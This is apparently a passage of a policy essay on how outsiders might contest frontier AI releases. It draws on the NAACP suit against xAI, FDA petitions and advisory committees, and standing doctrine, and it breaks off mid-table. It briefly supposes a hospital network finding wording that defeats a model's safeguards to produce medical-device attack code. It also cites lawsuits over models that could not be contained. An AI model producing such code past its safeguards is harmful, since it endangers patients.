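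They are relying on a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it when regulators haven't. If xAI started operating without the permits, as the NAACP alleges, the ordinary permit procedures were of little use, because there was no draft permit to comment on and no decision to appeal. An AI contest window would have the same weakness if a developer could avoid it by describing a new model as a minor update. Outsiders would need some way to make the developer file for a release.

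The Justice Department intervened and tried to end the lawsuit. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but ruled that it could not dismiss the case on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). A right to object to an AI release would be similarly weak if the government could cancel an objection whenever it favored the developer.

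On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusions that the plaintiffs have standing under the Clean Air Act and that the turbines do not count as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. The plaintiffs say the company installed and began operating the turbines between August and December 2025, so the neighbors have been waiting about a year for a ruling on their main claim, that xAI broke the law.

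The Clean Air Act lets the neighbors ask a judge to enforce limits on the turbines' emissions, but it gives them no way to argue that Grok itself is dangerous. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI, by contrast, cited the model's usefulness when it asked an appeals court to pause the case, saying that the military relies on Grok for targeting. Even if the NAACP wins everything it has asked for, xAI could train the same model on cleaner power and release it on the same day.

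## What can outsiders do about a drug before it is approved?

Unlike the Clean Air Act in the xAI case, drug law requires a review of the product itself. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. But outsiders get no formal window to oppose approval. The company submits its trial results and answers the agency's questions, and nobody else is a party to the case.

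Most of a drug's application file is confidential. According to *Want an investigation into data irregularities?* (Gaffney, 2022), the FDA generally can't even confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public, and it doesn't release the data before it approves the drug. Outsiders who doubt a drug must therefore rely mostly on what the company has chosen to publish. They can speak at a hearing if the FDA holds one, send comments to a public docket, or file a petition.

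### Hearings and dockets

The FDA sometimes asks an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, about a difficult application. It publishes briefing papers shortly before the meeting and sets aside time for members of the public to speak. The committee usually votes, but the agency can disregard the result. This process may give patient groups and independent scientists their only chance before approval to see the main trial data and respond to it in public.

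The agency also opens online files, called dockets, where anyone can submit written comments for these meetings and on draft guidance about how companies should test their drugs. It doesn't open a docket for every application, and it has no general duty to answer comments about whether to approve a particular drug.

FDA advisory committee meetings have become much rarer. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reported that 59% of the drugs approved in 2011 had gone to a committee first, compared with 6% in 2021. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to eight in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

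In September 2025, the FDA decided to phase out meetings of outside expert committees on individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, then the head of its drug center, said, "I don't think they're needed," as quoted in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He considered the meetings redundant, partly because the agency had begun to publish its rejection letters. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, replied that those letters contain only the FDA's own thinking, whereas a committee gives the agency outside experts' views before it decides.

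On April 30, 2026, the FDA held its first advisory committee meeting since July 2025, on two cancer drug applications from AstraZeneca, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). For the nine months before that, no outsider could speak at a hearing on any drug. The law requires the FDA to consult a committee about a drug with a new active ingredient or explain in its decision letter why it didn't, but that letter comes too late for anyone who wanted to be heard.

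The committees' influence is harder to judge. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports figures from the investment bank Jefferies showing that the FDA acted against committee advice in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved two drugs that committees had voted against and rejected one that a committee had supported. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, and the FDA may send committees only its hardest decisions.

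If Congress wanted public hearings on frontier models, it would probably have to require them for some releases, because an agency under pressure to decide quickly has a reason to skip optional hearings.

### Citizen petitions

A citizen petition formally asks the FDA to take or refrain from some action, such as strengthening the warning on a label or approving a drug. Anyone can file one, even if they haven't suffered any harm. Challenging the FDA's answer in court, however, requires standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone lacked standing.

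The agency is supposed to respond to an ordinary petition within 180 days, but it can respond that it needs more time. In 2018, it received a petition about sexual side effects that may persist after people stop taking certain antidepressants. It had not decided the petition six years later, when one of the petitioners sued, according to a brief from Public Citizen (2024). By then, European and Canadian regulators, who had received similar petitions at the same time, had acted to warn patients.

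Brand-name drug companies have also used petitions to delay generic competitors. Once a brand-name drug loses its legal protection, other companies can apply to sell cheaper generic copies. They don't have to repeat the original trials, but they must show that their version is bioequivalent, meaning that the active ingredient reaches its target at about the same rate and to the same extent. A brand company can petition the FDA to require more evidence of bioequivalence. The agency preferred to answer such petitions before approving the generic, so filing one could work like an automatic stay, even though no law required the delay. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, a Stanford-hosted study of these petitions, puts the value of a few months' delay at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

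### The Vancocin filings

The best-known case concerns Vancocin, an antibiotic capsule for a life-threatening gut infection. ViroPharma bought the rights in 2004 and had raised the price by almost 300% by 2011. The drug had no patent protection left, so its main defense against competition was the FDA's recommendation that generic companies run expensive trials on sick patients. In February 2006, the agency told one of those companies that laboratory tests of how its capsules dissolved would be enough. ViroPharma petitioned against this the following month.

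ViroPharma kept filing for six years. The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* lists 43 submissions to the FDA and three lawsuits. Of the submissions, 24 were the original citizen petition and its amendments and supplements. Another 18 were public comments, mostly on the FDA's draft guidance for Vancocin, and some were identical to the petition filings.

According to the FTC, ViroPharma's consultants had warned that the company could not persuade the FDA without clinical data, and it never submitted any. In 2008, consultants told ViroPharma that its petition was "the only thing holding up final approval" of a generic. In August 2009, an advisory committee voted 16 to 0 to endorse the laboratory tests. ViroPharma then made eleven more filings supporting its petition. The FDA denied the petition on April 9, 2012, and approved three generics the same day. Vancocin lost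 70% of its sales within a few months, according to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020).

The FTC sued in February 2017, alleging that ViroPharma had used sham filings to protect its monopoly, costing patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. It lost because it had waited too long. The statute it relied on let it sue a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, but the filings had ended almost five years before the suit, and ViroPharma, by then part of Shire, no longer owned Vancocin. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019, as summarized in Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019).

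No court decided whether the filings were illegal, so the FTC's account of ViroPharma's motives remains an allegation. The trial judge had rejected the company's argument that the right to petition the government made it immune from the suit, according to Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings*. But the appeals court warned the FTC that pursuing old petitions could discourage lawful ones, which the First Amendment protects (quoted in CA3blog's *New opinion — FTC’s suit against drug maker was filed too late*). An AI agency would face the same difficulty if it tried to punish bad objections afterward, so it would also need a way to stop them from causing much delay.

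### Section 505(q)

In September 2007, Congress added section 505(q) to the drug statute. The section covers petitions against pending applications for generics and for some other drugs that rely on earlier approvals. It did not apply to ViroPharma's petition, because that petition was already on file by then.

Under section 505(q), the FDA can't delay an approval because of a petition unless it reviews the petition and determines that a delay is "necessary to protect the public health". The agency then has 30 days to tell the applicant what the problem is. The petitioner must certify under penalty of perjury that the petition includes the unfavorable information known to the petitioner, and must disclose when it learned the facts it relies on and who, if anyone, is paying it to file.

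The FDA must make a final decision within 150 days. The limit was 180 days until it was shortened in 2012. The agency can't extend the deadline, even if the petitioner agrees. If it misses the deadline, the petitioner can treat the silence as a final decision and go to court.

For AI, this would be a compromise between a petition and an automatic stay. The hospital network would file its evidence about the infusion pumps, and the launch would go ahead on schedule unless the agency found a delay necessary. The network would have to say when it discovered the flaw and whether a rival developer was paying its lawyers.

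#### Did the rule work?

The 2007 law did not discourage companies from filing at first. Brand companies' petitions against generics rose from nine a year before the law to 16 a year after it. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) examined every 505(q) petition from 2011 to 2015 and found that brand companies had filed 92% of them and that the FDA had rejected 92%. Companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of the expiration of a patent or other protection, and nearly all of those failed.

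The FDA's own figures look less one-sided. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists 105 petitions resolved in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The agency denied 69% of them entirely and granted 25% in part. Carrier and Minniti counted petitions by filing date, so the periods don't match exactly, but much of the difference probably comes from how they treated partial grants. A partial grant doesn't necessarily mean the petition improved the decision, since the FDA may have agreed to something it was already planning to do.

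Petitions have since become rare. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal 2017 and three in fiscal 2023, the latest year for which it had listed a report by July 2026. In fiscal 2023 it received four new petitions and approved 841 applications of the kinds that section 505(q) covers. It reported that petitions had delayed none of those approvals.

The FDA thinks its 2019 guidance may have contributed to the decline. In that guidance, the agency explains how it will judge whether a petition's main purpose is delay and warns that it intends to refer such petitions to the FTC. Companies may also have concluded that petitions no longer gained them much time.

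The official count of delays may be too low, though. In *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, Carrier pointed out that the FDA did not count a delay if it answered the petition within the statutory deadline. If the FDA could have approved a generic on March 1 but spent until May 1 checking a petition's arguments, the generic would reach patients two months late, and the annual report would show no delay. The FDA also sometimes denies a petition on the day it approves the generic, as it did with Vancocin, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the petition delayed the approval.

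The law also lets the FDA deny a petition without a full review, but only if the petition's primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue "on its face". As of 2018, the FDA had never used this power. Officials can't tell a company's motives from a scientific argument, and they don't want to dismiss a warning that later turns out to be right. Carrier proposed instead judging petitions by whether they were filed promptly. For AI, a similar rule would suit a developer's rivals, who watch every launch, better than a hospital that discovers a flaw by accident.

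The FDA has mostly met the deadline, in part by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. The law therefore puts a brand company's complaint about a competitor ahead of petitions about the safety of drugs people already take, such as the one about antidepressants. An AI agency could avoid this by setting one deadline for all objections, or by basing deadlines on the danger alleged.

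### The short sellers and Cassava

The case of Cassava Sciences is a good reason for an agency not to ignore objectors who stand to profit, although the record of 505(q) petitions might suggest ignoring them.

Cassava was developing simufilam, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. On August 18, 2021, the lawyer Jordan Thomas petitioned the FDA to halt two trials of the drug until the agency had audited the company's research (Thomas, 2021, *Citizen Petition*). His clients turned out to be two scientists, David Bredt and Geoffrey Pitt, who had sold Cassava's shares short and would profit if the price fell.

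They alleged that published images and other data showed signs of manipulation. They also questioned why a second analysis of samples from an earlier trial produced much better results than the first. Cassava's shares fell sharply after the filing, according to Reuters' *Cassava Sciences faces U.S. criminal probe tied to Alzheimer's drug, sources say*. The company denied the allegations and later sued some of its critics for defamation.

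The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 without deciding whether the allegations were true. Gaffney reports three reasons: an investigation did not count as an "administrative action" that a petitioner could request, the agency's rules excluded requests for law enforcement, and a substantive answer could have revealed confidential information about an experimental drug. The FDA added that it took the issues seriously and had not decided whether to act on them. Cassava's chief executive, Remi Barbier, nevertheless treated the denial as a win. Fierce Biotech's *Cassava scores a win as FDA declines to intervene in petition* quotes him as saying that the petition process was "not to be trifled with by stock market participants".

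Much of what came out later supported the short sellers. In September 2024, the federal securities regulator, the SEC (2024), announced that Cassava would pay $40 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the earlier trial. The SEC found that Hoau-Yan Wang, a university scientist who had helped develop the drug, had learned enough to identify about a third of the patients and had then manipulated the data to make it look as if simufilam had greatly improved biological markers of the disease. The SEC also alleged that Cassava had advertised improvements in memory that disappeared when all the patients were included. Cassava and Wang settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

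A grand jury indicted Wang in June 2024, but in October 2025 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges permanently "in the interests of justice", according to Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws*. His law firm, Dykema (2025), called this a "complete vindication". The dismissal meant that no jury tested the allegations, but it didn't undo the SEC's findings.

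Simufilam failed in two large trials, which enrolled 804 and 1,125 people, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The smaller one was among the trials that Thomas had asked the FDA to halt. Clinical Trials Arena quoted Cassava's new president calling the results "unambiguous", and the company abandoned the drug as an Alzheimer's treatment.

The SEC's findings support the short sellers more strongly than the failed trials do. Most experimental Alzheimer's drugs fail, even those backed by honest data, and stopping a trial early could have left it unclear whether simufilam worked. But the short sellers were largely right that the earlier results were unreliable. Their financial interest may even have helped, because it gave them a reason to examine the data closely when Cassava's supporters had little reason to.

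More than three years passed between the petition and the SEC settlement, and the FDA's petition process produced no public finding. The hospital network could face the same problem at an AI agency. It would mainly be requesting an investigation, asking officials to repeat its test and find out how serious the flaw was. A law that gave it the right to petition would need to say that such requests count and that the agency must report its findings, even if some details stay secret.

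### Drug approval as a model for AI

People have often proposed regulating AI like drugs. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that AI needed an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, developed the idea later that year in *Safe before sale*. At the time, developers made their own launch decisions. The institute recommended that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products, should need approval before release and bear the burden of proving safety. It also wanted outside evaluators and civil society groups to have structured access to the models.

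That access would let the university group run its biology tests before the launch without depending on the developer's goodwill. But it would not let the group make a regulator respond to the results. An approval system would at least create a public decision to contest. If it also copied the FDA's confidentiality and optional hearings, outsiders might know less about a pending model than they now learn from a developer's announcement.

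The comparison is weakest on what officials would measure. Before a large drug trial begins, the company specifies which outcomes will count as success, and it usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The law requires substantial evidence that the drug works for a particular use. An objector can point out that a trial missed its main goal or left out some of the patients, and the FDA has decades of practice deciding how much that matters.

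A frontier model has no single intended use, and attackers change their methods in response to its safeguards. Nobody has agreed how many successful attacks make a model too dangerous to release, and there is no placebo to compare it with. The developer and the university group could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to launch. Even in drug regulation, the FDA took six years to settle the Vancocin dispute, which was about which test should count for a drug it had first approved in 1986.

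Outsiders could demonstrate a flaw in a model more easily than in an experimental drug. Almost nobody outside a trial can get hold of an experimental drug, and testing it properly takes months and many patients. With preview access to a hosted model, the hospital network could record the exact wording that defeats the safeguards, and officials could try it the same afternoon to see whether the flaw was real. They would still have to decide whether it was bad enough to delay the release.

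## Who would have standing against an AI deployment?

The hospital network could prove the flaw to officials in an afternoon, but it would still need standing to sue. Federal judges grant standing far more readily to people who want access to a model than to people who fear it will harm them.

### What a federal court asks for

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to genuine disputes between parties. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said a plaintiff must show that they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant's conduct is the cause, and that a court ruling is likely to repair or prevent it.

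Two members of a wildlife group objected to US-funded projects abroad that they said threatened endangered animals, including the Nile crocodile. Both had visited the region concerned and hoped to return, but neither had set a date or bought a ticket. The Supreme Court held that wanting to go back "some day" was not enough to give them standing. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but the Court held that this did not give them standing either, because a general interest in seeing the government obey the law is not a personal injury. If Congress let "any person" contest a model release, federal courts could still find that most of those people lacked standing.

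Justice Scalia also explained in his opinion that someone whom the government restricts can usually show injury easily, but someone who complains that the government has been too lenient with somebody else has to show much more.

Suppose Congress had created an agency to approve frontier models, and it approved one despite the pump finding. If the hospital network sued before the release, it would struggle to meet all three requirements for standing. Nobody has attacked its pumps yet. If somebody does, the immediate cause will be a criminal, not the agency or the developer. And if the criminal could get the same code from another company's model, blocking this one might not protect the pumps. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June, when it said people could get the same results elsewhere.

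### When everyone shares a small risk

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that widened the government's power to intercept foreigners' communications. Some had started flying abroad to talk to their contacts in person. The Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The harm they feared depended on five uncertain steps, such as officials choosing to target their contacts and a special court allowing it. Their travel costs did not count as an injury either, because they had chosen to pay them to avoid a harm that was too speculative.

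The harm the hospital network fears also depends on a series of events. Someone would have to find the wording that defeats the safeguards, want to attack hospitals, pick this network, get past its other defenses, and do all this before the developer fixed the flaw. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

The doctors who challenged the FDA's rules on mifepristone did not prescribe the drug, but they expected to have to treat women who had complications from it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), people who challenge the regulation of someone else must show that third parties will probably react in predictable ways that injure the challengers. The justices unanimously found the doctors' predictions too speculative. The U.S. Supreme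 Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) also rejected the argument that medical associations in the suit had standing because of their own spending on the issue.

These rules are especially hard to meet for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a release created a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 3,300 of the roughly 330 million people in the United States. The expected toll would be 33 deaths, which most people would consider a strong reason to delay. But each person's risk of dying would rise by only one in ten million, and nobody could say in advance who the victims would be.

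### Cases that point the other way

Courts have sometimes accepted a risk as an injury. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), conventional alfalfa growers had standing to challenge the government's approval of a genetically engineered variety because the risk of contamination was substantial enough that they had to pay to test their crops. The hospital network could make the same argument about the cost of securing its pumps, if it could show that the threat made the work necessary.

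The hospital network's case might not fail just because the attacker would be breaking the law, either. In 2019, the Supreme Court let states challenge a proposed citizenship question on the census. The states expected the question to keep some households from responding, which would cost the states federal money. Refusing to answer the census is illegal, but the Court still found the households' reaction predictable. The hospital network would have a stronger case if it had records of criminals using earlier models to attack hospitals.

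In 2006, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a statistical argument for standing from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The Council was challenging a rule that allowed some continued use of an ozone-depleting pesticide. Even an industry group that defended the rule estimated that it gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, and the EPA's estimate was higher. The Council had nearly half a million members, so it could expect at least two of them to get skin cancer because of the rule.

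That arithmetic would not work for the imaginary attack. A nonprofit with half a million members could expect only 0.05 deaths among them, and in 99 cases out of 100 there would be no attack. The D.C. Circuit also became more cautious a year later, in Public Citizen's challenge to a safety standard for tire-pressure monitors. Brett Kavanaugh, who was then a judge on that court and later wrote the Supreme Court's mifepristone opinion, said that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase.

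*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known precedent for suing over a harm that affects everybody. The EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Massachusetts challenge that decision. It held that an injury can be concrete even if the whole world shares it, and that a ruling need only reduce the risk, not eliminate it. But Massachusetts was already losing coastal land it owned to rising seas, and the Court gave its claim extra weight because it was a state. The closest AI equivalent would be a state whose hospitals had already suffered attacks that an earlier model made easier. That state might still be denied standing, since in 2023 the Court refused to let Texas challenge a federal immigration policy that had raised the state's costs.

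Congress could make these cases easier by creating procedural rights. In *Lujan*, Scalia gave the example of someone living next to the site of a proposed dam, who can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. If a law required the agency to answer objections, the hospital network could sue over a missing answer, but it would still have to show that the release threatened a concrete interest of its own, as the dam threatens the neighbor's home. The university group might do better with a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for campaign finance information that they said the law required a group to disclose, even though millions of other voters lacked it too.

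### The customer who wanted Fable back

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June shutdown, had a much easier argument for standing. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employs software developers in Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

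Legion's situation fits the three requirements for standing well. Legion lost something it was paying for. Anthropic withdrew the models only because it had no other way to comply with the government's order, and a judge could set that order aside.

Even a plaintiff with standing may not get a ruling. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which plaintiffs normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore argued that the order exceeded any power the government might cite. Rasser notes that Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize executive decisions of great economic or political importance.

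The more immediate problem was that Fable came back a week after the suit began. Legion asked the court to restore its access while the case continued, according to *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026), but there may have been nothing left for a judge to restore. In an earlier export-licensing case, the State Department dropped its policy of refusing a company's applications before the company's appeal was decided, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute. Legion could reply that its case fits a recognized exception because another shutdown is likely and would again end too soon for a court to review it. No ruling in the case had come to light by early December 2026.

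### The nonprofits that want development stopped

On November 12, four nonprofits filed a much broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

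The groups sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, so Article III does not apply. They are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles;
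- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across the board;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers might be unable to contain.

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge, so even a reasonable fear of future catastrophe doesn't give someone standing.

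The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to threats from the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted this kind of loss as grounds for standing. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy on doctors' referrals. The court held that staff time counts if the organization spent it responding to a threat to its mission, and not on preparing the lawsuit. A nonprofit may therefore have standing in California based on an expense that would not give it standing in federal court. The companies could still argue that the nonprofits exist to warn about dangerous products and would have spent the time anyway.

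If the companies moved the case to federal court and a judge found no Article III standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court rather than dismiss it. But standing would only get the nonprofits a hearing. They would still have to convince a judge that building a more capable model is unlawful or a public nuisance, even though disclosure laws such as SB 53 are based on the expectation that companies will keep doing it. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

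State attorneys general don't need to show lost money or property under Proposition 64. Other states also let their own lawyers sue for the public. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida later asked for an order barring OpenAI from building any new model without outside oversight. The motion, filed in September, was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it isn't clear how much the lawsuit influenced that decision. Eight more states sued the company in October. The hospital network can ask an attorney general to take its case, but it can't appeal a refusal.

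### Whom an agency can admit

Article III restricts courts, not agencies, so an agency can hear people whom a federal judge would turn away. In the classic example, the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ and Black residents of Mississippi opposed a new license for WLBT, a television station in Jackson, in 1964. They accused the station of excluding Black viewpoints. According to one complaint, it had used a "Sorry, Cable Trouble" sign to interrupt a network program featuring an NAACP lawyer.

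The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to admit a church and local viewers as parties when they contested the license renewal of WLBT, a television station. It normally heard only objectors who had an economic stake or whose own broadcasts the station would disrupt, and it considered itself the viewers' representative. In 1966, the D.C. Circuit ordered it to let responsible representatives of the audience take part. Judge Warren Burger wrote that the FCC could choose among community groups rather than hear them all, and that the cost of taking part would keep numbers down. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the license anyway. In 1969, the same court threw out the renewal, and WLBT's owner eventually lost the station. The viewers had evidence that the FCC lacked, because the church had organized volunteers to monitor the broadcasts.

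An agency can also be stricter than a court about who may bring a challenge. Envirocare, a company that disposed of radioactive waste, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for hearings on permits that would let two other companies take such waste. Although the law promised a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected", the NRC rejected the requests because the harm Envirocare claimed was competitive (Cordes, *Litigation Report*, 1999). It reasoned that letting companies routinely challenge a competitor's advantage would frustrate the law's aims more than advance them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusals in *Envirocare of Utah, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999), holding that the agency was free to set its own test for admission to its hearings.

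The law professor William Jordan (2000) agreed with the result but warned that the reasoning gave an agency enough discretion to exclude the public as easily as a competitor. Agencies have since lost some of that discretion, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency. But judges can also read a statute narrowly, as they did in *Curtin* with a trademark law open to "any person." So if Congress wants hospitals and universities to be able to contest a release, it would be safer to name them.

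In cases about licenses to build or operate a nuclear reactor, the NRC has traditionally presumed that anyone who lives within about 50 miles has standing. A neighbor doesn't have to calculate the odds of an accident but must still raise at least one specific, supported objection to the license.

Standing to contest a frontier model can't depend on living near it, so an AI agency could instead presume standing for types of objectors based on what the model can do. If tests showed that a model could write attack code for medical devices, any hospital that used such devices could object without having to predict who would attack them. The hospital could establish standing in one line and use the rest of its filing to explain the risk to its devices. This approach has a weakness, because the agency would rely on known capabilities, and people exposed to a danger that the tests had missed would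 not have presumed standing.

A law can name a group without giving it a right. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and separated duties on agencies from rights that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework, for example, directs agencies to notify people who may be affected by the government's use of AI, but states that it creates no enforceable right. A frontier AI law could likewise require officials to consider the safety of hospitals without giving hospitals a way to complain if officials fail to do so.

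### Losing without an appeal

Objectors who can bring a challenge before an agency may be unable to take it to court. In 2006, the nonprofit Consumer Watchdog asked the US patent office to reexamine a patent on human embryonic stem cells. The patent belonged to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which manages patents for the University of Wisconsin. Consumer Watchdog argued that the patent burdened publicly funded research in California. The law let anyone request a reexamination and appeal if they lost.

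The patent office upheld the patent, and Consumer Watchdog appealed. In 2014, the Federal Circuit refused to hear the case because the nonprofit did no stem cell research and had no plans to, so the decision had not injured it. Congress could let the nonprofit challenge a patent at the patent office, but could not waive Article III's requirement that it show an injury to appeal in federal court. WARF could have appealed if it had lost, because it would have lost its patent.

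An AI agency would face the same imbalance. A developer whose release the agency blocked could go to court, while a nonprofit that had opposed an approved release probably couldn't. Officials who wanted to avoid being overruled would have a reason to approve. Congress could reduce the problem by creating an appeals board inside the executive branch, like the EPA's, because Article III's standing requirement would not apply there.

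Other people have a plausible injury but no place in the agency's case. Texas and a local landowner, Fasken, opposed a license for a nuclear waste storage site in West Texas. The Department of Justice's *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. State of Texas* asked the Supreme Court to decide who counts as a "party aggrieved" under the statute that governs such appeals. In June 2025, the Court ruled 6–3 that neither Texas nor Fasken could challenge the license, because neither had become a party to the licensing case. Texas had only sent comments, and the Commission had refused to admit Fasken. A hospital network that only commented on a model might lose its right to appeal for the same reason.

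### How Europe separates groups from individuals

The European Union's courts make it even harder for individuals to bring a challenge. Someone challenging a decision addressed to somebody else must generally show "direct and individual concern". In *Plaumann* (1963), a German company that imported clementines challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the duty on them. The Court of Justice held that a decision must affect challengers because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, and the company failed this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

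Families from several countries tried to challenge the EU's climate targets as too weak, arguing that droughts, heat and floods affected each of them differently. The Court of Justice dismissed their case in 2021 because climate change affects everybody in one way or another, and being affected differently did not single them out. Under this test, a harm becomes harder to challenge as more people suffer it. A European hospital would probably lack standing to challenge the AI Office for allowing a dangerous model to stay on the market, since thousands of hospitals would face the same threat.

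Environmental groups can challenge some EU decisions without showing any injury. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 international treaty, promises the public access to environmental information, participation and justice. Under the EU regulation that applies it, a group can ask an EU institution to review its own administrative act for a breach of environmental law. The group must be an independent nonprofit whose main stated aim is environmental protection, and must have been active for more than two years. It has eight weeks to make the request, and the institution normally has another 16 to reply in writing. A group that is unhappy with the reply can go to the EU's courts.

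Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to request a review. One route requires a sufficient public interest and the support of at least 4,000 people from at least five EU countries, with at least 250 from each. Wide support therefore helps an objection get heard, even though a widely shared harm counts against standing under *Plaumann*. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for civil society groups that want to challenge how the Commission handles a model.

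The two-year rule would keep out a front group set up the week before a launch, but it would also exclude a serious new safety organization. Because the test covers a group's aims rather than its competence, an AI agency would still have to check the evidence itself.

### A paid objector for internet domains

In 2012, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, received 1,930 applications for new endings to web addresses, such as .hospital and .amazon. Competitors and trademark owners could defend their own interests, but the general public might have no one to defend it, so ICANN appointed and funded an Independent Objector, the French law professor Alain Pellet.

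Pellet did not need a personal stake to object. He could object only on the grounds that a domain would offend widely accepted legal norms of morality and public order, or that a significant part of the community it referred to opposed it. He also had to wait until at least one person had publicly opposed the application, which stopped him from inventing controversies. He filed about two dozen objections, and outside experts decided them.

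One of Pellet's objections concerned .amazon, a domain that the retailer wanted and governments in the Amazon region opposed. In January 2014, an expert rejected the objection, partly because he did not think the domain would materially harm the region's communities. ICANN turned down the application a few months later anyway, on the advice of its committee of governments. Amazon got the domain after a long dispute. A public objector can give a neglected interest a formal hearing, but that may not matter much if powerful governments can get what they want another way.

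Anyone could read a proposed domain name, but an advocate in an AI version would need access to the model before release and staff who could test it. An AI version would also have to drop the requirement of a prior public objection, or at least count confidential tips, because outsiders may know little about an unreleased model.

### Who would make a good objector

A useful objector has something at stake, knows something the agency doesn't, and has no strong reason to mislead it. Few of the candidates meet all three conditions. The last column gives a rough estimate of each candidate's chances in federal court before a release, assuming there is an agency decision to challenge.

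| Candidate | Stake | Knowledge | Motive | Federal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and customers | Access, cost and reliability | How the model performs in their work | Most want the release | Strong against a restriction, weak against a release |
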